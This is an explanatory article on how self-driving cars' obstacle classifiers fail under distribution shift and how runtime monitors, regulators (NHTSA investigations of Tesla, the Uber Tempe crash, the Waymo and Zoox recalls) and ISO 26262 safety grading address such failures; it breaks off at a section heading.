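# Monitoring a self-driving car's obstacle classifier when road conditions differ from its training data

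## The classifier, the monitor and the shift

An obstacle classifier is the part of a self-driving car's software that labels a region ahead of the car as obstacle or road. It is a neural network, which engineers train by collecting images that people have labelled and adjusting the network until its labels agree with the human ones. They do not write the rules it uses to tell a pedestrian from a patch of wet asphalt. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) regard learned models as the only workable way to find pedestrians in camera images. They also point out that nobody can write a full specification of what such a model should do, so nobody can check the model against one.

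The classifier tends to work well on images that resemble its training images. Fog, a replacement camera, a foreign city or a mattress on the road can produce images that do not, and the classifier may then give a wrong label without any sign of an error. A difference between operating data and training data is called a distribution shift. A monitor is a component that runs alongside the classifier and raises an alarm when the car should not rely on the classifier's output.

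### From a camera frame to the brakes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. One camera frame triggers all four stages. The camera records the image, and the classifier gives each region a score between 0 and 1 for "obstacle" and compares that score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier labels a region that scores 0.3 as road. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make it label the same region as an obstacle, along with any shadow or puddle that scores 0.25.

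Many networks first sort every pixel into one of the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled street scenes, and later software groups those classes into obstacle and road. Other training data have only the coarse label. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), for example, describes an obstacle dataset in which 31 types of object are all labelled "obstacle". The coarse label is often enough for deciding whether to brake.

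Tracking then links the labels from successive frames into objects, each with a position and a speed, and passes a list of these objects to the planner. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitoring design for automated vehicles, each entry in such a list has a class, a position and an orientation. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and low-level controllers work the brakes. If the classifier labels an obstacle as road, the obstacle is not added to the list and the planner does not brake for it.

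Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), classifies 10 frames a second and brakes at 6 m/s². It travels 1.39 m between frames and needs 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 16.1 m to stop once the brakes engage. Its tracker reports an object only after three obstacle labels in a row, so that a single stray label does not trigger the brakes. If an obstacle comes into view 20 m ahead and the classifier labels the first three frames correctly, the car travels 2.8 m before the tracker reports the obstacle. The remaining 17.2 m is just enough to stop in, ignoring delays in the computer and the brakes. If the classifier errs on the third frame, the count starts again and the report comes three frames later, when the obstacle is 13.1 m away and the car can no longer stop in time. If the obstacle had come into view at 60 m, the car would still have had room to stop after the same error.

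### Errors of the classifier and errors of the monitor

The classifier has four possible outcomes. It is correct when it labels a real obstacle as obstacle or free road as road. Labeling a real obstacle as road is a miss, and labeling free road as obstacle is a false obstacle. The monitor also has four outcomes, but they depend on whether the classifier was right.

| Outcome of the classifier | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent |
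|---|---|---|
| Correct obstacle | False alarm | Correct silence |
| Correct road | False alarm | Correct silence |
| Miss | Correct alarm | Missed alarm |
| False obstacle | Correct alarm | Missed alarm |

"False positive" and "false negative" can refer to errors by either the monitor or the detector. For Ferreira and colleagues, a true positive is an invalid input that the monitor rejects, so a false positive is a needless alarm. In work on object detection, a false positive is normally a reported object that does not exist. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses "false negative" for an object that the detector misses, which is the error its monitor is meant to catch. Someone who reads "5% false negatives" therefore has to check whether the figure describes the detector or the monitor.

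The errors also differ in their consequences. If the classifier misses an obstacle, the car can hit it at full speed. If it reports a false obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily, which mainly endangers whoever is driving behind. A false alarm from the monitor interrupts a journey that was going well, while a missed alarm leaves the car as exposed as it would have been without a monitor.

### What a shift changes

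Write x for the image of a region and y for its correct label. The training data are a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of image and label. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The first form separates how often each image occurs from whether it shows an obstacle, and the second separates how often obstacles occur from what they look like. Which of these factors changes depends on the type of shift.

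Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Brightness and contrast drop, but a cyclist is still an obstacle. Other causes they give include a sensor mounting that works loose, more rain than the designers allowed for, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain. Rain can also affect lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the rainy scenes of *DriveOSS* (2026), a driving dataset, the lidar picks up visibly fewer returns from the road surface. If a monitor relies on a second sensor, the same weather may therefore shift that sensor's data too.

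Semantic shift is the appearance of kinds of object that the training data did not contain. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, give lost cargo, wildlife and road debris as examples. A network with only the Cityscapes classes has no correct label for a dog crossing the road. A two-label classifier does have one, "obstacle", but nothing in its training linked similar pixels to that label. Because P(y | x) has not changed, semantic shift is formally a special case of covariate shift for a two-label classifier. The distinction still matters in practice because cleaning up the image or switching to a backup sensor can help against fog or a failing camera, whereas Ferreira and colleagues advise against relying on a better estimate when the object itself is new.

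The third change is in how often obstacles occur, so P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Suppose 1 region in 100 of the training data holds an obstacle, and a dark, blurred patch is ten times as common among obstacles as on free road. The odds that such a patch is an obstacle are 10 × 1/99, a probability of about 0.09, so "road" is the sensible label. Now the car enters a long stretch of roadworks where 1 region in 10 holds an obstacle. The odds become 10 × 1/9 and the probability 0.53. Cones and asphalt look the same as before, but a classifier that still reports 0.09 and labels these patches "road" will be wrong about more than half of them.

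Authors use these terms differently. Ferreira and colleagues call new kinds of object "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for familiar kinds in an unfamiliar state, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer images. Hodge and colleagues add concept shift, in which the definition of a label changes. Deliberate attacks, such as black lines painted on the road to look like a lane marking, are a different problem, because the attacker designs the input to fool the network and may well fool a general-purpose monitor too.

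Designers declare an operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they intend the system to drive. The limits of the ODD do not coincide with those of the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned to recognise it from the handful of training images in which it appears. The network may also fail on a sign with plenty of training images because of the settings that the engineers chose for training. A map or a rain sensor can detect that the car has left its ODD, but not that a sign was rare in the training data. For cases like that, engineers use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which scores how much an input differs from the training data, not whether the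 classifier has got it wrong.

### Why confidence stays high

The obvious monitor would read the classifier's own confidence and raise an alarm when it drops. To see why this disappoints, look at where the number comes from. The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each class, say r for road and o for obstacle. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into values that sum to 1:

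p(obstacle) = exp(o) / (exp(o) + exp(r)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r − o))

The obstacle probability depends only on the difference r − o. If r = 5 and o = 1, it is 0.018, and the network gives road a probability of 98%. If r = −5 and o = −9, both classes fit far worse, but the obstacle probability is still 0.018. Softmax only compares the two classes with each other, so its output can't show that neither fits.

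The softmax value can reflect ambiguity between known classes, such as when a distant grey patch could be asphalt or a grey box. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites several statements to this effect from earlier papers, including the claim that such ambiguity in the data is the only uncertainty softmax captures reliably.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a stronger result about ReLU networks, whose units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every raw score is a straight-line function of the input. When almost any input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each raw score changes at its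 own constant rate, so the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit, and the leading class's softmax value approaches 1 as the input moves further from the training data.

Each pixel in a camera image has a maximum brightness, so its value cannot grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues say the theorem does not directly apply to images. Their measurements are more relevant to a car. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The network's mean confidence was 0.949 on new photographs of those ten kinds and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. This drop was too small to be of much use. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the new animal and vehicle photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

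Softmax confidence has the same weakness on roads. Shoeb and colleagues compared methods on LostAndFound-NoKnown, a test set of 1,043 images with unfamiliar objects on the road. A confidence threshold that flagged 95% of the pixels on those objects also flagged 33% of the ordinary pixels. Several other methods kept that second figure below 5% on the same test set, which suggests that the problem is the confidence score rather than the images. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues replaced softmax confidence on their off-road robot for this reason (*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, 2026).

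Training can fix part of the problem. When Hein and colleagues also trained their network to give low confidence on noise images, its mean confidence on house numbers dropped to 0.263. It stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other kinds of everyday things and look much more like the training set. An unfamiliar object on a familiar street is probably closer to the CIFAR-100 case. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing methods, which it says choose their substitutes for unfamiliar data by rules of thumb and do not target the regions where overconfidence is most likely. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) instead attributes overconfidence to using a single best set of network weights and ignoring how uncertain those weights are.

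### Detecting an error without the answer

A person has labelled each image used in training and testing, but nobody labels the images the car sees on the road. The error may become apparent a second later, when the mattress fills more of the frame and the classifier relabels it as an obstacle, but by then the car has travelled 14 m. A monitor therefore has to infer the error from indirect signs.

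Yatbaz and colleagues found that low confidence, the obvious warning sign, did worse than chance at identifying a lidar-based detector's faulty frames. The detector draws boxes around objects instead of labelling regions. The researchers counted a frame as faulty if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 m ahead, as it did in 918 of 6,019 test frames. When they ranked frames by low confidence, a random faulty frame ranked as more alarming than a random sound one only 44% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. They suggest this is probably because faulty frames tend to be crowded, and in a crowded frame the detector has high confidence in at least one object. A missed object may also leave no box, and so no score to inspect. A classifier that scores every region avoids this last problem, but its scores have the defects of softmax.

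A monitor can use four sources of information. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) distinguishes three: the classifier's input, its internal activations (the values the network computes on the way to its answer) and its output. Ferreira and colleagues add other sensors. Checks on the input can detect water drops or a failing camera before the classifier runs, but they don't take into account how the classifier will interpret the image. Internal activations carry more information about that, but using them takes more computation, and researchers have no settled rule for which layer to read. Checking the output takes little computation, for instance when looking for an object that appears and vanishes from frame to frame, but the output reflects the classifier's overconfidence. Data from a lidar or a second camera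 can be used to check whether something solid stands on the road, but simple sensor signals help little in identifying it. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks.

### Who acts on the alarm

The value of an alarm depends on who has to respond to it. In driver assistance, a human supervises throughout and must take over when the system fails, so the alarm can warn the driver. In automated driving, the system must cope by itself, at least within its operational design domain (ODD). Automation is commonly rated on a scale from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation with no limit on where the car can go. Hodge and colleagues argue that higher levels call for stronger safety assurance because the surroundings become less predictable.

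Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control back to a human can be hazardous when time is short. If the driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the scene and reach the pedal, the example car travels 27.8 m before braking starts, well over its whole braking distance. Emergency braking, the other default, may be unsafe on a motorway. An automated car also has no supervisor to dismiss false alarms, and each one that leads to hard braking endangers the traffic behind.

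## How a shift makes the classifier fail, and what has happened on the road

A wrong label causes harm only through what the car does next. In fog, the classifier may miss a stopped lorry in every frame, recognise it a second too late, or switch between "obstacle" and "road" from frame to frame. It may also mistake a hard shadow for an obstacle, so that the car brakes unnecessarily. Even when the car detects an object early enough to avoid it, the car may still hit it because the software misjudged what the object was or where it was going.

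Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, graded several of these hazards for cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. They treated a missed object in unfamiliar conditions as a cause of fatal injury, and assumed no driver could step in quickly enough after a late response. They thought a driver could possibly regain control after a false obstacle, but that grade holds only while somebody is at the wheel and paying attention. The grades rest on the researchers' judgement rather than crash or test data.

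### An obstacle missed in every frame

Suppose a stack of timber has fallen onto the road 60 m ahead of the example car, and no training image showed anything like it. The classifier labels the timber "road" in frame after frame, and 4.3 seconds later the car hits it at 50 km/h. Until then the car drives as it would on an empty road, so a passenger gets no warning either.

The classifier had 43 frames in which to label the timber correctly, but a classifier tends to repeat its errors because successive frames are nearly identical. The car moves 1.39 m between frames, which at a distance of 60 m enlarges the image of the timber by about 2%. The light, the dirt on the lens, the timber and the network's weights are the same as a tenth of a second earlier, so the network computes nearly the same score. If errors in successive frames were independent, a classifier that misses an obstacle in 1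 frame out of 10 would miss it for a full second, ten frames in a row, only once in 10 billion cases.

Suppose the classifier still misses 1 frame in 10 overall, but after one miss the chance of another is 9 in 10. The probability of missing ten frames in a row becomes 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 26. A test that only counts wrong frames gives both classifiers the same 10% error rate, so testers must also record how long the misses last to notice the difference. A shift tends to prolong misses because its cause persists. Fog may last all morning, and a scratched lens stays on the car until a mechanic replaces it.

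The harm from a persistent miss depends on speed. A car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a collision at 100 km/h involves four times as much energy as one at 50 km/h, and a collision at 8 km/h involves about a fortieth as much as one at 50 km/h. In a recent case, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars around a car park with a phone app. NHTSA had reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries, and closed the case in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Whatever the software got wrong in those crashes, the low speed mostly kept the damage minor.

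### An obstacle recognised too late

Fog reduces contrast most for distant objects. The classifier may give a stopped lorry an "obstacle" score of 0.2 at 80 m, 0.4 at 50 m and 0.7 at 30 m. With a threshold of 0.5, it doesn't detect the lorry until the car is less than 50 m away and has used up road it needed for braking.

If a car travelling at speed v would otherwise have stopped just short of the obstacle, a delay of t seconds means it travels vt farther before braking. If it then brakes at rate a, it hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2avt). The table gives the impact speed for braking at 6 m/s².

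| Speed before braking | 0.1 s late (one frame) | 0.3 s late (three frames) | 1 s late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 11 km/h | 20 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 15 km/h | 25 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 21 km/h | 36 km/h | 66 km/h |

A car at 30 km/h needs 5.8 m to stop. If it has only that distance when an obstacle appears, recognising the obstacle one second late means that the car reaches it before braking at all. This is rare, because the classifier usually has much more road in view. At 100 km/h the car needs 64 m, and fog can easily hide an obstacle at that distance. Late recognition is therefore mainly a danger at high speed, but it is also a danger in town when a child steps out from behind a parked van, because the car then has no spare distance at any speed.

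### A label that flickers

When an obstacle's score stays close to the threshold, small changes in the image determine the label. Spray from a lorry or moving wipers may be enough to change it. The classifier then alternates between right and wrong labels, and the tracker, which needs three obstacle labels in a row, keeps restarting its count.

If the classifier labels each frame correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the tracker needs (1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p)) frames on average to get three correct labels in a row. That is 3.7 frames at p = 0.9, 6.4 at p = 0.7 and 14 at p = 0.5. The example car travels 18 m in 14 frames, compared with 2.8 m when the first three labels are right. Errors that follow a regular pattern can delay the tracker more than random ones. If the labels repeat the sequence obstacle, obstacle, road, the classifier is right in two frames out of three, but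 the tracker never reports the obstacle.

Engineers can relax the rule, for instance by accepting two obstacle labels in the last three frames. The tracker then reports a flickering obstacle sooner, but it also reports a false obstacle sooner. Flicker is easier for a monitor to detect than a steady miss, because the label changes are visible in the classifier's output even when the correct label is unknown.

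Besides the delay, the tracker loses an object's earlier positions each time it drops the object and later starts tracking it as a new one. It would have used those positions to calculate the object's speed. In slow traffic, the next few frames replace them before anything happens, but at higher speeds there may not be time, as in the Tempe crash described below.

### Braking for an obstacle that is not there

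When the planner brakes for a false obstacle, the danger is a rear-end collision. If the car brakes to a standstill and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, that driver needs a gap of 21 m at 50 km/h and 42 m at 100 km/h. Many drivers leave less. At walking pace, the same error only jolts the passengers.

Many Tesla drivers have complained of what they call phantom braking. From February 2022, NHTSA investigated the problem in 695,000 cars, and its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) summarized the case in June 2026. Typically, a car on cruise control or in a more automated mode lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. These figures imply a deceleration of 1.5 to 8.9 m/s², and the upper end is more than the example car's full braking.

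NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates and identified no collision among them. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists. Complaints had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. But publicity may explain some of the earlier peak, since complaints to the agency rose around recalls and news coverage.

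The agency did not trace the braking to a particular component. Tesla's data showed some behaviour that coincided with its change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and the shadows would be consistent with a false obstacle in the camera image. But an error in tracking or planning could cause the same braking. The absence of collisions is partly due to the people in the cars, who typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so the record is weaker evidence of safety for a robotaxi than for a supervised Tesla.

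### An obstacle with the wrong kind or motion: Tempe, 2018

To predict where an object will be, the software needs to know how it is moving. Suppose a pedestrian stands 4 m to the side of the example car's path, 40 m ahead, and walks towards it at 1.4 m/s. She and the car will reach the same point in 2.9 seconds. If the software detects her but mistakes her for a stationary object, it predicts a clear road and the car hits her.

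Something close to this happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the crash happened at night on a dry road lit by street lamps. Bad weather therefore played no part. If there was a shift, it was the unusual sight of a person pushing a bicycle across a main road away from any crosswalk.

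The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB findings in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. At about 40 mph (64 km/h), its speed shortly before the crash, a car covers roughly 100 m in that time and can stop in 27 m by braking at 6 m/s², so it had ample time to stop. The system kept tracking her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

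The system changed its classification of her several times, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported from the investigation. According to *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the crash, each change reset the tracking, so the software did not register that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, but the system took her for something stationary and planned to swerve around her. Moments later it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course, which made the plan useless.

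By then about 21 m remained. Even full braking would only have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h, and Uber's developers had disabled the emergency braking and steering because, according to *Blind Spot*, they were known to behave erratically. The car slowed gently instead, and alerted the safety driver about a second later. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that she had been watching a video on a phone. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. This is the company's own estimate for a known crash, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

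So the classifier got the kind of object wrong, the tracker discarded the history that would have revealed her motion, and the planner had no adequate response left. Yet a classifier with only the labels "obstacle" and "road" might have been right for the whole 5.6 seconds, since a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object are all obstacles. A monitor that checked only for missed obstacles would then have correctly raised no alarm. A check for repeated changes of class, or for objects that lose their track and reappear at the same place, could have detected the problem.

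### Tesla's monitor in glare, fog and dust

Unlike the Tempe case, a larger American case involves the suspected failure of a monitor for poor visibility. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and intervene when necessary. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

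NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, after four crash reports, and described the problem as a failure of the system's controls to react appropriately to poor visibility (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024)). In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. It now describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that may be related.

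In the crashes the agency has reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. An alert one second before impact is too late for a driver who needs two seconds to look up and brake. Tesla's answers led the agency to further crashes in similar surroundings, where alerts were again missing or too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are the agency's observations from an unfinished investigation, and it writes of "concerns" and an "alleged defect" but has not concluded that the cars are defective.

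By that account, the detector missed the vehicle ahead, and the monitor raised its alarm too late or not at all. The two failures plausibly had a common cause, because low sun that washes out the image of a car also washes out the image a camera-based monitor uses to estimate visibility. NHTSA has not established a common cause, but the possibility is one reason to ask what a monitor shares with the component it monitors.

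Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned about the updated version as well as the original, and in March 2026 it still did not know when the update had gone out or to which cars. Tesla also told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for such crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. When it closed the first stage of the case, NHTSA recorded a public statement by Tesla that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras.

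NHTSA therefore sent Tesla detailed questions in July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked for counts of the monitor's correct alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and correct silences, as well as the thresholds and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise the problem after an obscured stretch comes into view, how long it then takes to issue the alert, and why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A correct, timely alarm can still fail if the driver does not notice it, and NHTSA believes drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that they had to intervene.

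In this case, NHTSA also asks Tesla for every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce phantom (needless) braking in poor visibility, and for any loss of correct detections that came with it. If engineers raise the score at which the car brakes, it brakes for fewer false obstacles but misses more real ones. Tesla's answer should show whether its changes had that effect in fog or glare.

The investigation was still running in the autumn. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and needless braking (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). The error counts were still due on 12 August. NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. In November Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD and claimed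 "25x better handling of safety critical cases", along with better detection of debris and standing water. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which give no test data for the claim. According to the same notes, driver monitoring became less strict in the faster driving profiles, where drivers have the least time to react to a late alert.

### How far detection falls

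Nobody can calculate how much more often the system fails in fog or low sun from the nine crashes alone, because that also requires the miles driven in those conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, but not for the miles driven in fog or low sun. The crash count may also be too low, for the reasons Tesla gave.

The distance at which the system detects an object would be a more direct measure, and the agency has also asked for the maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It has made a separate request for the maximum distance at which the system can tell what the object is. The distinction matters because a car can brake for an object it hasn't identified, but it has to recognise a pedestrian to predict that they will step off the kerb. None of the public documents in the case contains these distances.

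An average over a test set can hide the distances at which a detector fails. Suppose that in fog a detector still finds every obstacle up to 40 m away but none beyond that. If 9 in 10 labelled obstacles in the test images are closer than 40 m, the test will show a loss of only 10%. The example car can stop in 16 m, so this loss hardly matters in town. On a motorway, a car travelling at 100 km/h that starts to brake 40 m from an obstacle still hits it at 61 km/h, which can be fatal. To judge how dangerous a reported loss of accuracy in rain, at night or in a new city is, a reader therefore needs to know how far away the missed obstacles were.

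### The robotaxi recalls of 2026

A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so its software must decide what to do about a hazard as well as recognise it. In 2026 Waymo, which operates such taxis in several American cities, recalled its fleet of 3,791 vehicles because the software could make the wrong decision about a flooded road. On 20 April one of its cars, with nobody inside, entered a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (International Business Times UK, 2026), citing NHTSA's recall letter, reports that the software could recognise the hazard and slow the car, but still let it drive into standing water on faster roads.

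According to NHTSA's description, the software recognised the water and the planner failed, so a perception monitor should not have raised an alarm. Perception would have contributed to the failure if the software had underestimated the water's depth, but NHTSA's wording does not suggest that, and an obstacle monitor would not check depth anyway. Waymo described the problem with impassable flooded lanes as "an area of improvement". While it developed a permanent remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, which keeps the cars away from deep water but does not improve their judgement of it.

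A second Waymo recall, in June, is harder to attribute to an obstacle classifier. It covered nearly 3,900 robotaxis and followed incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. The software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones on freeways, according to the recall notice described in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This is a failure of perception, but not necessarily of the classifier. The asphalt behind a closure sign may be clear, so a classifier that labels it "road" can be right about every region of the image while the car is in a closed area. To catch this, a monitor would have to check the scene against the meaning of the signs and cones, or against a current list of closures.

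On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) stresses that investigators had not confirmed this. Until they have the car's data, nobody can tell whether the classifier, the monitor or the planner caused the crash, or rule out that a person was driving.

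Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled its software in July because smoke may confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). Shortly before, NHTSA had called on the industry to improve how its cars respond to emergencies. A dense plume may look like a solid object and make the car brake for a false obstacle, or it may hide a fire engine and make the car miss a real one. "Confused" could describe either error, or a planner that receives a correct report of smoke but has no suitable response. The remedies differ. A second sensor might show that there is nothing solid in the plume, while a car that cannot see through the smoke has to slow down or stop.

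## What the safety standards and regulators ask

The standards that engineers cite most often when they design a monitor are voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of them, and companies follow them because customers write them into contracts and because doing so is a recognised way to show that a design is careful. Governments set the binding rules. The European Union requires manufacturers to get approval before they sell an automated car, and the United States requires companies that run automated cars on its roads to report certain crashes. These rules include little detail about how to build a monitor, so engineers get most of that detail from the voluntary standards.

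### Grading a fault by the harm it could do

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk caused by faults in electronics and software. ISO published the current, second edition in 2018 and is preparing a third.

The work begins with a hazard analysis of the whole car. Engineers list ways the car could misbehave, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and pair each with the situations where it could happen. They then grade each pair for severity (S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that may well be fatal), exposure (E1 to E4, how often the situation arises) and controllability (C0 to C3, how hard it is for the people involved to prevent the harm). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these grades into an automotive safety integrity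 level (ASIL). When severity and controllability are both at least 1, the level can be found by adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary good engineering is enough.

A team might grade four hazards of the example car like this:

| Hazard | S | E | C | Sum | Result |
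|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a pedestrian at 50 km/h, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The same, with an attentive driver | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Hard braking for nothing at 50 km/h, another car close behind | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Hard braking for nothing at walking pace | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |

The first two rows use the same classifier, but the second has no driver, and that difference alone raises the result from C to D.

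For each hazard, the engineers write a safety goal, such as that the car must brake for a pedestrian in its path. They pass the goal's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) down to the requirements on the camera, the computer, the software and the brakes. A higher ASIL calls for stricter reviews, more thorough tests and lower hardware failure rates. The engineers also add safety mechanisms, which detect a fault and keep it from causing harm. One common mechanism runs the same program on two processor cores and compares the results to detect a defect in either core. The mechanism must act within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time a fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event.

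ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a requirement between two elements, which is called ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the two must be independent enough that no single cause makes both fail. Two brake circuits that can each stop the car meet the first condition, but they fail the second if they share a power supply.

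### A wrong label without a fault

In the example of the timber that has fallen onto the road 60 m ahead, every component behaves as designed. The camera works, the memory holds the right weights and the program runs as its developers wrote it. Both processor cores compute the label "road", so comparing their outputs detects no fault, and the car drives into the timber.

ISO 26262 offers little here because it assumes the specification is safe and deals with departures from it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, illustrates this gap with potholes. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for a bad surface, the analysis finds no malfunction when the car keeps its speed, and no safety requirement results. The same would happen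 with lost cargo on the road.

Even with a complete specification, an obstacle classifier would be hard to reconcile with ISO 26262, under which engineers are expected to correct every error they find. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m. Enough testing will always turn up some combination of clothing, light and background in which the classifier fails this requirement. Engineers can make such failures rarer, but they can't eliminate them as they would a programming error.

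The numerical targets in ISO 26262 don't help either. For an ASIL D goal, the standard sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure, such as a memory cell failing with age, in 100 million hours of operation. The example car classifies 36,000 frames an hour, so applying the same figure to wrong frames would allow fewer than one in 3.6 trillion. No image classifier comes close to that. It also wouldn't be a sensible requirement, because forty wrong frames in a row can kill but a single one at 60 m does no harm.

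Werling and colleagues at BMW lean towards treating a gap in the training data as a kind of design fault, which would make a separate standard unnecessary. They point out that other industries count a sensor's limitations as part of functional safety. The rationale given in ISO 21448, the separate standard, is that the remedies differ: a faulty chip needs a replacement or a backup, while a weak classifier needs more data, another sensor or a narrower ODD. Werling and colleagues accept this, but object that most of the development work is the same and that two parallel sets of documents can leave gaps in responsibility. With a monitor for a dirty lens, for example, a broken washer pump is a fault, but mud on the lens while the pump works is an operating condition, so two teams might each expect the other to handle the blocked view.

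### Insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them

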